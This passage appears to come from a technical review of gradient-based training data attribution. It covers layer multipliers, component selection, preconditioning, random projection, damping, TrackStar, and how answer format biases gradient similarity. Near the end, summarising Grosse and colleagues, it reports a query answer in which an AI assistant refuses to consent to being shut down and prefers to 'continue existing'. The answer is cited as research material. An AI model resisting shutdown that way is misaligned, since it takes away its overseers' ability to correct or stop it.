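The choice doesn't have to be all or nothing. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, give each group of parameters, usually a layer, its own multiplier. For the plain dot product, the score becomes

$$S(z,q) = \sum_j w_j\,\nabla_j L(z,\theta)\cdot\nabla_j L(q,\theta), \qquad w_j \ge 0,$$

where $\nabla_j$ is the part of the gradient that belongs to group $j$. Setting a multiplier to zero leaves the group out.

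Nobody knows the true influence of each example, so the method learns the multipliers without labels. For each query, it divides the average of the $k$ highest scores by the length of the vector of all the scores. It then adjusts the multipliers to maximise the average of this ratio over many queries. Suppose there are four training examples and $k$ is 1. A layer that scores them 4, 0, 0 and 0 gets a ratio of 4/4 = 1, while a layer that scores all of them 4 gets 4/8 = 0.5. The method therefore gives more weight to layers in which a few examples score much higher than the rest.

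The ratio doesn't measure whether the right examples stand out, since a layer would also do well if one mislabelled example got a huge score for every query. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the multipliers inherit some of the biases of the attribution method they start from.

The main test of the results was the linear datamodeling score, which measures how well the attribution scores predict differences in output among many models trained on random subsets of the data. A score of 100% means perfect rank agreement. Because the test involves retraining, it measures causal relevance. The language model was a GPT-2 small trained on 232,585 Wikipedia passages, and the test passages were separate from those used to learn the multipliers.

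| Model | Attribution method | Without multipliers | With multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, images | TracIn | 11.4% | 23.9% |
| ResNet-18, images | TRAK | 16.9% | 23.3% |
| ViT-B/16, images | TracIn | 9.7% | 17.6% |
| ViT-B/16, images | TRAK | 14.8% | 16.7% |
| GPT-2 small, text | TracIn | 6.3% | 9.2% |
| GPT-2 small, text | TRAK | 12.7% | 14.6% |
| GPT-2 small, text | EK-FAC, an approximate influence function | 15.1% | 18.3% |

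Every method improved, and plain TracIn improved a lot on images. On text, TracIn with multipliers still did worse than TRAK without them, so choosing the layers well did not make up for the missing curvature correction. All the text scores stayed low.

Li and colleagues also took one training step on the top 128 passages together, a version of the tail-patch test, and measured the rise in the probability of the query text. The multipliers increased this rise from 4.66% to 5.60% for TracIn, but only from 7.77% to 7.88% for TRAK. Random passages produced a rise of 0.39%. In a third test, they ranked images by how strongly each influences itself, which tends to expose wrong labels. On ResNet-18, the multipliers raised TracIn's score from 54 to 61, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

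Their experiment with an image generator is more directly about irrelevant results. They trained Stable Diffusion on 20 pictures each of ten subjects, ten styles and ten backgrounds, then generated pictures that combined the three, such as a watercolour of the Pokémon Eevee in a bamboo forest. They also learned separate multipliers for each aspect, using query pictures that varied only that aspect. The table gives the percentage of the top ten training pictures that matched the generated picture on each aspect. It covers only subjects, styles and backgrounds that did not appear in the pictures used to learn the multipliers.

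| Multipliers | Same subject | Same style | Same background |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | 61.8% | 17.5% |
| Learned for subject | 50.6% | 30.6% | 18.4% |
| Learned for style | 15.2% | 73.0% | 10.9% |
| Learned for background | 29.8% | 41.4% | 26.6% |

Without multipliers, nearly 99% of the top results matched the generated picture in one of the three ways, but most matched only its style. These style matches would look irrelevant to someone who wanted to know where the picture of Eevee came from. Giving more weight to other layers brought up pictures of the right subject, although about half the results still matched on something else. *Form Over Content* proposes learned weights as a possible way to separate style from content in text, but does not test them.

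Each layer has only one multiplier, so if a layer contains both a common direction and useful information about the query, lowering the multiplier reduces both equally. Li and colleagues suggest learning a multiplier for every weight, but warn that this could overfit.

### Selecting components

*Select or Project?* (Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared choosing a few parts of a model with random projection, which compresses the whole gradient. The researchers divided a language model with 1.2 billion weights into 113 components: the embeddings and seven weight matrices in each of 16 layers. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved the results. Because dot products add up across components, they only had to calculate each component's dot products once.

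Their test used 988 prompts and answers from the model's training data. In the first version, another language model paraphrased each pair, and they used gradient cosine to pick out the original from five candidates with similar wording. In the second, the model being studied wrote its own answer to the paraphrased prompt. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| Gradients compared | Paraphrased pair | Model's own answer |
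|---|---|---|
| All components | 99.3% | 21.8% |
| Embeddings only | 99.3% | 23.1% |
| MLP gate matrices, average | 99.2% | 25.6% |
| Attention value matrices, average | 98.0% | 19.8% |
| Best selected set | 99.8% | about 36% |

The first version of the test was too easy to show differences between most of the options. In the second, the full gradient did barely better than guessing, while a small selected set of weights reached about 36%. Random projection used 1% of the dimensions and reproduced the full gradient's similarities with over 99.9% agreement on the paraphrased pairs, so it made the same mistakes. Selection took about four hours of computing, compared with more than 900 hours for the projections as the researchers ran them.

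The 36% may be too optimistic. Hinterleitner and colleagues describe no separate set of queries for checking the selection, so some of the gain could come from choosing components that happened to suit these 988. Chance is unlikely to explain all of the gain, since the sampling error for a fixed set of components would be only about 1.5 percentage points. More fundamentally, the original training pair may not be what most influenced the model's new answer. If other examples influenced it more, a method that correctly ranked them higher would fail this test.

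The best components also vary between studies. Vitel and Chhabra found that LoRA matrices on the attention values were the best at detecting wrong labels, usually in the middle layers of the larger models. In *Select or Project?*, the value matrices did slightly worse than guessing on the model's own answers, and the middle layers did worse than the first and last ones. The studies used different models, training methods and tasks, and a layer that reveals a wrong label may not be the one that identifies the source of an answer. A choice of layers therefore needs checking on the task it is meant for, using queries that weren't used to make the choice.

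## Shrinking dominant directions: preconditioning and projection

A common gradient direction usually spans many weights, so leaving out a layer also discards whatever else that layer contains. Preconditioning instead divides gradients by their typical size along each direction before comparing them. Matches along directions where almost every gradient is large then count for less.

### Dividing each direction by its typical size

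The calculation starts with the average outer product of the training gradients $g_1,\dots,g_n$:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,g_i^{\top}.$$

For any unit vector $u$, $u^{\top}Ru$ is the average of $(u\cdot g_i)^2$, the squared component of each gradient along $u$. The eigenvectors of $R$ are the gradients' principal directions, and each eigenvalue is the mean squared component along its eigenvector. The square root of the eigenvalue is the typical size of a gradient's component in that direction.

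Multiplying a gradient by $R^{-1/2}$ divides its component along each principal direction by the typical size of that direction. Doing this to both gradients gives

$$\bigl(R^{-1/2}g_q\bigr)\cdot\bigl(R^{-1/2}g_i\bigr) = g_q^{\top}R^{-1}g_i,$$

which is an influence function with $R$ in place of the Hessian. Splitting the correction between the two gradients makes it possible to normalise them afterwards. The resulting cosine ranks examples in the same way as the version of RelatIF that limits the change in losses, if $R$ replaces the Fisher matrix there too.

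$R$ averages the squares without first subtracting the mean gradient. If the components along a direction have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, their mean square is $\mu^2+\sigma^2$. If the components along the common direction have mean 10 and standard deviation 1, their typical size is $\sqrt{101}$, or about 10.05, and dividing by it brings them down to about 1. A covariance matrix does subtract the mean, so using it instead would divide the components by their standard deviation of 1 and leave them near 10.

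$R$ also accounts for loss gradients that cancel. In the earlier example, the components of the four loss gradients along the common direction averaged zero, but their mean square is 0.66, so $R$ still reflects a typical size of 0.81.

Preconditioning keeps the common direction but stops it from dominating. The gradients now have a mean square of 1 along every direction, so in 4,096 dimensions the common direction contributes 1/4,096 of their average squared length.

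The earlier made-up example had a query gradient of (3, 1, 0) and three training gradients: (1, 1, 1) for the related example, (1, 0, 0.1) for the generic one and (5, 0, 2) for the large one. Suppose the typical sizes of the three coordinates across the whole training set are 10, 1 and 1. Dividing each coordinate by its typical size changes the query gradient to (0.3, 1, 0) and the training gradients to (0.1, 1, 1), (0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.5, 0, 2). The table shows the cosines with the query after this division and after several other treatments.

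| Treatment | Related | Generic | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Divide by typical sizes (10, 1, 1) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Divide by typical sizes (3, 1, 1) | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Keep only coordinate 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove coordinate 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing by 10 puts the related example far ahead. With division by 3, the generic example still scores higher, 0.68 to 0.65. The ranking flips when the typical size of coordinate 1 is about 3.2. So a method can shrink the right direction and still return the wrong example if it doesn't shrink it enough.

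### Random projection

Researchers use the word "projection" for several operations that affect irrelevant matches in different ways. Random projection saves space. One gradient of a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at half precision (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*). Multiplying each gradient by the same matrix of random numbers compresses it to a manageable length, and the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that this approximately preserves dot products.

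Random projection therefore also preserves the irrelevant matches. For two nearly perpendicular gradients of length 1, compressing to $k$ dimensions typically changes the dot product by about $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.004 for 65,536 dimensions. A cosine of 0.94 with a generic example would stay very close to 0.94. That is why the randomly projected gradients in *Select or Project?* made the same mistakes as the full ones.

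In a very large training set, random projection can also add a few false matches. Among 365 million passages, errors of this size would raise the cosines of the most affected passages by about 0.02. This matters only if the true matches have cosines nearly that low.

The method in *TRAK* combines random projection with preconditioning. It starts from the output $f = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the correct answer, and treats the trained model as if this output were a linear function of the weights. Write $\phi(z)$ for the randomly projected gradient of $f$ on example $z$, and $\Phi$ for the matrix whose rows are these vectors for all the training examples. The score of training example $i$ is then

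$$\phi(q)^{\top}\,(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\,\phi(z_i)\,(1-p_i).$$

$\Phi^{\top}\Phi$ is the number of examples times the matrix $R$ for these projected gradients. The factor $1-p_i$ is the model's error on the training example, so an example that the model already gets right with high confidence has a score close to zero. TRAK averages over several models trained on random subsets of the data and sets the smallest scores to zero, but it doesn't normalise the gradients.

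*TRAK* introduced the linear datamodeling score, on which the method did about as well as datamodels with less than a hundredth of the compute on average. Datamodels learn each example's effect from a huge number of retrained models.

Compressing gradients can preserve their dot products but still distort their preconditioned scores. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) analyses this problem. For example, suppose $R$ has eigenvalues 100 and 0.01, and both gradients are (0, 1), so they lie along the direction with the small eigenvalue. Their dot product is 1 and their influence score is 1/0.01 = 100. Now compress each gradient to one number by adding its two entries. The dot product is still 1, but the compressed $R$ is 100.01, so the influence score falls to about 0.01, because the compression mixes the rare direction with the common one and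 preconditioning then shrinks both.

Hu and colleagues prove that avoiding this completely requires at least as many dimensions as $R$ has non-zero eigenvalues. If a model has more weights than training examples, the number of non-zero eigenvalues can be as high as the number of examples.

### Keeping or removing the top directions

Another kind of projection keeps only the leading principal directions. Most gradients share these directions, so keeping only them can worsen the problem of irrelevant matches if the method doesn't rescale them. In the table, keeping only coordinate 1 gives all three examples a cosine of 1.

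Several methods keep only the leading gradient directions and divide each by its typical size. One is *Gradient Atoms* (2026), which looks for learned behaviours by breaking each training gradient into a few components. *Gradient Atoms* says that without the rescaling, directions along which the loss curves sharply would obscure "semantic structure". Rescaling stops the common directions from dominating but can't recover the rare ones that the projection discarded.

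Those rare directions matter for causal relevance. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) calculated influence scores for two image classifiers using only the directions whose curvature exceeded a threshold, which they varied from 0.1 down to 0.00001. The higher the threshold, the worse the scores predicted the results of retraining.

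The opposite operation removes the leading directions and keeps the rest. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used it in *DeGMatch* to select training data for reasoning. From 93,000 long worked solutions to mathematics problems, they aimed to find those that would most improve a model on a particular test, represented by 50 reference problems. In five sets of candidate solutions, the top 50 principal directions accounted for 87% to 89% of the variance left after subtracting the mean gradient. Rankings based on the original gradients were much the same for any choice of reference problems.

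To see which directions distinguished one target from another, they ranked the candidates using small groups of reference problems and tried to tell from each ranking which of five targets the group came from. They identified the target 56% of the time from rankings that used only the top 50 directions and 71% of the time from rankings that excluded the mean and the top 50, compared with 20% for guessing. The top directions were less specific to the target, but removing them still discards information about it.

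Correcting the gradients had a small effect on the trained models. Lee and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,000 selected solutions and averaged its scores on four sets of competition problems. Matching the directions of the original gradients gave 44.9, subtracting the mean raised this to 45.3, and also removing the top 50 directions raised it to 45.9. Random selection gave 41.4. On one of the four sets, the original gradients did better than the corrected ones, 36.9 to 34.6.

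These results are weak evidence about irrelevant matches because an ordinary text-similarity filter had already limited the candidates to problems like the reference ones, and the experiment measured the trained models' performance, not whether the selected solutions were about the right subject. Lee and colleagues also say they don't yet know which reasoning skills the removed directions represent.

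### Cheaper estimates of the curvature

For a model with 8 billion weights, the full matrix $R$ would have $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries. Every practical method therefore approximates it, and the approximation determines which common directions the correction can shrink.

The simplest approximation keeps only the diagonal, which holds the mean squared gradient of each weight. Training algorithms such as Adam maintain running estimates of these means, so dividing by their square roots takes almost no extra computation. This scaling works well against "rogue dimensions", because one huge activation entry makes the gradients large on the particular weights it feeds into.

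A diagonal correction can miss a common direction spread evenly over many weights. Suppose a model has two weights, and its gradients have a typical size of 10 along the direction where both weights change equally and 1 along the direction where they change oppositely. Then

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 50.5 & 49.5\\ 49.5 & 50.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal entries are equal, so dividing by their square roots scales both weights' gradients by the same factor and leaves every cosine unchanged. Only the off-diagonal entries contain information about the common direction. A block-diagonal approximation keeps the off-diagonal entries within each layer or group of layers and drops those between groups, so it can shrink a direction spread over the weights of one group.

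K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes these blocks much smaller. It relies on the fact that the gradient of a linear layer is the outer product of an error signal $d$ and input activations $a$. If the two are statistically independent, the average outer product of the layer's gradients splits into two small matrices, $S$, the average of $dd^{\top}$, and $A$, the average of $aa^{\top}$. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, these have about 17 million entries each, while the full block would have 280 trillion. The preconditioned overlap of two single-token examples in that layer is

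$$(d^{\top}S^{-1}d')\,(a^{\top}A^{-1}a').$$

K-FAC therefore corrects the error factor and the activation factor separately. The rogue entry in XLNet's final layer makes the matching diagonal entry of $A$ very large, so after the correction the rogue entry adds only about 1 to the dot product of two activation vectors.

The independence assumption is often wrong. For example, a single weight might have an activation of 10 and an error of 0.1 on half the examples, and an activation of 0.1 and an error of 10 on the other half. Every gradient is then 1, so the true mean square is 1. K-FAC multiplies the average squared activation by the average squared error, each about 50, and gets 2,500. It would shrink this weight's contribution 2,500 times too much. EK-FAC, a refinement, keeps K-FAC's principal directions but measures the gradients' actual mean square along each one.

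*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) tested how these shortcuts affect influence scores in small networks that classify handwritten digits. Closer approximations to the Hessian consistently gave more accurate scores. Most of the error came from wrong sizes, and EK-FAC corrects these but not the directions. Sindlinger and colleagues describe K-FAC as in theory the most faithful of the three methods they compared, though it takes more computing.

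Wang, Nguyen and colleagues propose ASTRA, which starts from the EK-FAC answer and improves it over a few hundred steps. It reached a linear datamodeling score of about 50% on many tasks, and often about 60% when they averaged the scores from several trained models. For an image classifier with convolutional layers, which EK-FAC handles poorly, ASTRA with averaging reached 60%, compared with 25% for EK-FAC.

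### Damping

Preconditioning can amplify noise. If gradient components along a direction have a typical size of 0.001, dividing by that size multiplies them all by 1,000, including those that are there by chance. Damping limits this by adding a constant $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue, so the method divides by $\sqrt{\text{eigenvalue}+\lambda}$.

Too much damping undoes the correction, because a very large $\lambda$ makes the method divide every direction by nearly the same number. In the made-up example with typical sizes of 10, 1 and 1, the eigenvalues are 100, 1 and 1. Setting $\lambda$ to 10 turns them into 110, 11 and 11, and the generic training example ranks first again, by 0.66 to 0.65.

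Damping also makes random projection safer. Hu and colleagues show that with damping, the number of dimensions needed depends on the effective dimension,

$$d_\lambda = \sum_j \frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of $R$. Directions whose eigenvalues are much larger than $\lambda$ count as nearly 1, and those whose eigenvalues are much smaller count as nearly 0. If $R$ has eigenvalues of 100 and 1 and another thousand eigenvalues of 0.001, a $\lambda$ of 0.1 reduces the effective dimension from 1,002 to about 12.

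The choice of $\lambda$ has a large effect. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) varied the settings of several attribution methods on image and text models. In one case, raising $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the linear datamodeling score of an influence function. The paper also explained why TRAK had become less accurate when it used more dimensions, which TRAK's inventors had not explained. TRAK used no damping by default, and with enough damping the extra dimensions helped.

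The best value of $\lambda$ differs between models and datasets, and finding it by retraining would take hundreds of runs. Wang, Deng and colleagues therefore propose choosing it from the gradients of the trained model. Their goal is to predict the results of retraining accurately. A value that makes those predictions accurate might still leave template-like or generic passages at the top of a ranking, and they did not check for that.

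Work on compression has the same limitation. Heo and colleagues precondition each gradient with EK-FAC, keep the leading directions of the result, and store only the sign of each component, plus one scale for each weight matrix. For GPT-2, their method predicted the results of retraining better with 96 kilobytes per training example than other compression methods did with 1,536. Removing the examples it ranked highest and retraining also harmed the model more than removing those the other methods ranked highest.

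Heo and colleagues could not retrain the larger models, which had up to 32 billion weights, so they measured how closely the compressed rankings agreed with those from full EK-FAC gradients. On GPT-2, compression methods that agreed more closely with EK-FAC had also predicted the results of retraining better, with a rank correlation of up to 0.95. But if EK-FAC ranks an irrelevant passage first, a compression method that agrees with it perfectly will too.

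### TrackStar

Chang and colleagues measured both kinds of relevance, which makes their results for TrackStar the most useful ones on preconditioning. For a passage or query $z$, TrackStar calculates

$$G(z) = R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}},$$

and the score of a passage is the cosine between its $G$ and the query's. The loss gradient covers every token of a training passage, but only the answer tokens of a query. $V$ is the diagonal estimate of the squared gradients from Adafactor, the algorithm that trained the model. TrackStar divides by its square root before compressing the gradient, since each number in the compressed gradient mixes many weights.

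$P$ randomly projects each gradient to 65,536 dimensions. It splits the weights into 16 groups and projects each group's part of the gradient to 4,096 dimensions, and $R$ has a separate block for each group. Even compressed, the gradients of the 365 million training passages took up 87 terabytes. Results for the 8-billion-parameter model were still improving as the projection reached this size, so compression may cause some of the remaining errors.

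With an ordinary $R$, many of the same passages appeared for different queries because they resembled the queries' wording. The queries all followed templates such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", so their gradients shared large components. Because such wording is rare in the training text, an $R$ estimated from training passages does little to shrink those components.

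Chang and colleagues therefore estimated a second matrix from the queries themselves and mixed the two:

$$R = w\,R_{\text{query}} + (1-w)\,R_{\text{train}}.$$

Suppose the template's direction has a mean square of 400 among the queries and 1 among the training passages. Using the training matrix alone, TrackStar would divide this direction by 1. With $w = 0.9$, the mixed mean square is about 360, so TrackStar divides the direction by the square root of that, about 19.

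Using only the query matrix would overcorrect. If a direction specific to one fact has a mean square of 0.001 among the queries, dividing by its typical size would magnify it by a factor of about 32, along with any noise. When its mean square among training passages is 1, the mixture limits this factor to about 3, so the training matrix damps the magnification. A query matrix built from too few queries may also have no inverse.

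They set $w$ so that the mixture would shrink roughly the top 1,000 of the 65,536 directions in the queries. This gave $w = 0.90$ for a collection of single sentences and $w = 0.99$ for the full training text, whose longer passages have larger gradients. They call the choice of what to shrink "somewhat subjective". They use the ordinary $R$ for queries with no common template.

### Relevance and influence on single sentences

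The first test searched 19.6 million sentences from encyclopedia abstracts for 5,415 facts, each stated in about 2.5 sentences on average. Chang and colleagues measured semantic relevance by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first sentence that states the fact. The score is 1 if that sentence comes first for every query and 0.1 if it always comes tenth. They measured causal influence by the tail-patch score, averaged over the top ten sentences. The table also includes two ordinary search methods, BM25 and a model called Gecko that compares the meanings of texts.

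| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting sentence in the top ten | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.064 | 11.4% | +0.35% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.266 | 35.8% | +0.65% |
| Cosine with ordinary $R$ | 0.290 | 39.9% | +0.85% |
| Cosine with $V$ | 0.300 | 41.3% | +0.71% |
| Cosine with $V$ and ordinary $R$ | 0.295 | 40.6% | +0.87% |
| TrackStar ($V$ and mixed $R$) | 0.365 | 49.6% | +0.90% |
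| TRAK | 0.001 | 0.1% | −0.02% |
| BM25 | 0.592 | 77.3% | +0.41% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 79.4% | +0.31% |
| Sentences known to state the fact | – | – | +0.52% |

Normalising produced about two thirds of the total gain in mean reciprocal rank, the measure of relevance. Preconditioning with the ordinary $R$ then raised relevance only slightly, from 0.266 to 0.290, but raised influence substantially, from +0.65% to +0.85%. Mixing the queries into $R$, a correction aimed at the wording of the questions, produced the largest gain in relevance after normalising, from 0.295 to 0.365, but raised influence only from +0.87% to +0.90%.

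TRAK scored 0.401 when Chang and colleagues gave it only 300 wrong sentences to choose from for each fact, as earlier studies had done. Much of its failure in the full search came from using one average error for a whole sentence instead of a separate error for each token. Correcting that in an otherwise improved version raised the score from 0.001 to 0.122. Small tests had hidden the problem, and other methods tested only on small collections may have similar ones.

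BM25, an ordinary search method, was much better than TrackStar at finding sentences that state the fact, but training on TrackStar's top ten results raised the probability of the answer more than twice as much as training on BM25's. TrackStar's results also raised it more than sentences known to state the fact did, both for facts the model already knew and for facts it got wrong.

The tail-patch score favours gradient methods here because TrackStar searched 19.6 million sentences for those whose gradients best matched the query, while the sentences that state the fact were fixed in advance. But TRAK's earlier retraining test gave a similar result, so the advantage probably doesn't come only from how Chang and colleagues measured influence.

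### Results on the full training text

The second test searched all 365 million passages of C4, the web text used to train the model. Another language model labeled passages by whether they stated the fact, and a manual check found about 12% of these labels wrong. All three gradient methods in this table include the correction by $V$.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Tail-patch score |
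|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |

The dot product failed almost completely, because C4 passages can be up to 2,048 tokens long and the long ones had large gradients. Preconditioning with the mixed $R$ raised mean reciprocal rank by about a third over the cosine, a larger improvement than on single sentences, but it raised the tail-patch score by only 8%.

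Chang and colleagues were surprised that their corrections improved the tail-patch score. Normalising and preconditioning both favour passages that affect the query more than they affect the model in general. The tail-patch score does not penalise general effects, and a passage that changes many outputs could also raise the probability of this one. Removing such passages from the top of the ranking could therefore have lowered the score. Because it rose, they conclude that the passages with large general effects were mostly noise and that the corrections have "an overall denoising effect".

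Part of the improvement from normalising may simply come from Adafactor, which normally caps the size of each update. With this cap, a passage with a very long gradient may not move the weights any further than other passages do. If the cap applied to the tail-patch steps, a step's effect would depend mainly on the gradient's direction, so the cosine would predict it better than the dot product. The cap would not explain why preconditioning with $R$ also helps.

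Random projection could explain some of that. Its errors grow with the lengths of the gradients it compresses, so a large common component adds random errors to every score. Shrinking that component after the projection also shrinks most of those errors. Neither explanation has been tested directly, but both are consistent with the uncorrected rankings being very noisy.

Some of TrackStar's remaining mistakes are matches that preconditioning could not be expected to fix. For the query that Jean-Baptiste Forest was born in Paris, the top passage was about Jean-Baptiste Le Divelec, who turned a Stanley Kubrick film into hundreds of animated images. The first name is rare in the training text, so preconditioning would tend to give a match on it more weight. For another query, with the answer "English", one of the top passages repeated the line "Sorry, this entry is only available in English"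 with small variations. Preconditioning divides gradients by their typical sizes, which does not stop such repetitions from adding up.

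## Shared answer format, and queries designed to cancel it

TrackStar needed a special correction because queries written to the same template kept matching the same passages. Answers can also share a format, such as a single letter, a "yes" or "no", or a worked solution. Gradients that match because of a shared format point in similar directions, so normalizing their lengths doesn't remove the match.

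Ordinary benchmarks can't show whether gradients match on form or content, because the two usually go together. Tests of factual knowledge tend to be multiple-choice, so a method that responded only to the multiple-choice format would still appear to find examples that teach facts.

### Varying the task and the format separately

In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues separated answer format from content by rewriting questions from each of five benchmarks in seven answer formats. The benchmarks cover general knowledge, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and predicting the output of code. Two formats are binary (True/False and Yes/No), four ask for one of four options (labelled A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4), and one asks for JSON, a structured notation that programs use to exchange data. The answer to a question about the capital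 of France might therefore be "True", "B" or a JSON entry containing "Paris".

This produced 35 datasets of 64 examples each. For every example, the researchers computed the gradient of the average loss on the answer tokens, leaving out the weights tied to particular words. To compare two datasets, they averaged the cosine similarity between gradients over all 4,096 pairs with one example from each.

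Noise in the individual gradients lowers this average, and some datasets are noisier than others. Kim and colleagues correct for this by treating each gradient, scaled to length 1, as a direction $\mu_A$ common to its dataset plus random noise $\eta$:

$$g = \sqrt{c_A}\,\mu_A + \sqrt{1-c_A}\,\eta.$$

If the noise averages zero and is independent between examples, two examples from dataset $A$ have an average cosine of $c_A$. An example from $A$ and one from $B$ have an average cosine of $\sqrt{c_A c_B}\,\cos(\mu_A,\mu_B)$. Dividing the measured average $\hat c(A,B)$ by the square root therefore gives the cosine between the two common directions:

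$$\tilde c(A,B) = \frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\,c_B}}.$$

Suppose the average cosine is 0.04 for pairs within $A$, 0.09 for pairs within $B$, and 0.024 for pairs across the two. The square root of the product of the two within-group averages is $\sqrt{0.04 \times 0.09} = 0.06$, so the corrected alignment is $0.024 / 0.06 = 0.4$.

| Benchmark | Format class | Corrected alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | About 0.4 |
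| Same | Different | About 0 |
| Different | Different | −0.001 |

These are averages over eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion weights. Mathematics questions with four options align with four-option trivia questions, but not with the same mathematics questions in True/False form. The order was the same at ten checkpoints from the training of OLMo, an open language model, starting after its first billion tokens. It was also the same at ten checkpoints of another model, Pythia, and after each later stage of OLMo's training as an assistant.

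The gradients do contain information about the task. A dataset's corrected alignment with itself is 1 by definition, and it drops to about 0.4 when the format stays the same but the questions come from another benchmark, so content matters when formats match. Between datasets with different formats, sharing a benchmark does not measurably increase alignment.

The experiment is also weak evidence about individual facts. When two datasets contain the same 64 questions in different formats, only 64 of the 4,096 pairs match a question with itself. Even if each of those pairs had a cosine of 0.5, they would raise the uncorrected average by less than 0.01. The correction also applies to whole datasets, while an attribution method ranks single examples by their noisy, uncorrected cosines. In those cosines, the effect of format is weaker than one would expect from the 0.4 figure.

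Kim and colleagues did not test why format has this effect, but the error factor offers a partial explanation. Suppose a model gives each of the letters A to D a probability of 0.1 and gives the other 0.6 to a word that would begin a full sentence. If the correct answer is A, the errors on the four letters and the word are (−0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6). If it is B, they are (0.1, −0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6). The cosine between these is 0.17, even though the answers differ, because both examples train the model not to begin a sentence. If the model already gave each letter 0.25 and the word 0, the cosine would be −0.33. The alignment persists in models trained to follow instructions, which usually give a letter when asked for one, so similar activations from similarly laid-out prompts probably contribute too.

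### The examples that LESS selected

If format dominates gradient similarity, methods that choose training data by gradient similarity should favour the target's format. Kim and colleagues checked this on the selections that Xia and colleagues released for LESS. They sorted the selected examples by answer format using a rule-based program, which agreed with hand labels on 27 of 30 examples, and compared each format's share of the selection with its share of the whole pool.

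Letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection for MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark, as in the pool. Chain-of-thought answers, which include the reasoning, were 2.4 times as common in the selection for BBH, and short answers were 1.9 times as common in the selection for TydiQA. The BBH ratio depends on which answers are labelled chain-of-thought. The program gave that label to only 6% of the answers in a source made up of chain-of-thought data, and applying it to the whole source lowers the ratio to 1.7.

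Examples with letter answers make up about 3% of the MMLU selection, 3.7 times their 0.9% share of the pool. LESS selected 5% of all examples and roughly 18% of those with letter answers, so it passed over most of the examples in MMLU's own format. Long answers make up about two thirds of the pool but only about 14% of the MMLU selection, so most of the selected examples must have some other kind of answer, probably a short phrase or a yes or no. This is consistent with a preference for brief answers as well as a preference for multiple choice, and the audit can't separate the two.

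Xia and colleagues had interpreted their selections differently, writing that LESS "goes beyond surface form cues" to find examples of the reasoning a task needs. Their main example uses a Bengali question about a passage of Bengali history. BM25 matched it with a Bengali fill-in-the-blank exercise, and a method based on the model's activations selected a Bengali hate speech classification task. LESS selected an English question about a passage on quantum computers.

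The English example differs in language and subject but shares the task of answering a question from a passage. The answers also share a form, since both questions ask when something happened and both answers are little more than a year (1905 and 1998). Xia and colleagues noted that, for BBH, LESS selected mainly from a source of chain-of-thought data, and they found this intuitive.

Both readings are consistent with the improvement in the trained models. On the three benchmarks, models trained on LESS's selections scored 1.7 to 3.5 points higher than models trained on BM25's. Kim and colleagues concede that examples in the target's format often improve benchmark scores, but say they object to the claim about reasoning skills. By the causal standard, an example that taught the model to answer with a letter belongs in the ranking, whatever its subject.

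### Abstract matches in pretraining data

Two studies of pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, found matches that depend much less on form. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) used EK-FAC to search at least 10 million training passages for ones that influenced given answers. In one query, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would prefer to "continue existing". For a model with 810 million weights, the top 20 passages shared short strings of words with the answer. One described an Israeli government that had "no right to continue existing". For a model with 52 billion weights, the top passage came from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and another described a man dying of thirst in a desert. Both share a theme with the query but few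 of its words.

A query about trading safety for helpfulness gave a similar result. The smaller model's top passage contained the phrase "race to the bottom", which is also in the answer, while the larger model's top passage discussed how to design goals for an AI system.

This pattern has two qualifications. First, Grosse and colleagues left out passages whose influence came from very few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. For each passage, they took the square root of the sum of the squared token scores and divided it by the sum of the scores' absolute values. The result is 1 if a single token carries all the influence, 0.71 if two tokens share it equally and 0.1 if a hundred do. They marked passages with a ratio above two thirds as spurious, though they say they don't know whether such passages are errors or real influences. The published examples therefore exclude many results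 that looked irrelevant. Second, one aspect of form mattered in the large models. A passage had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer.

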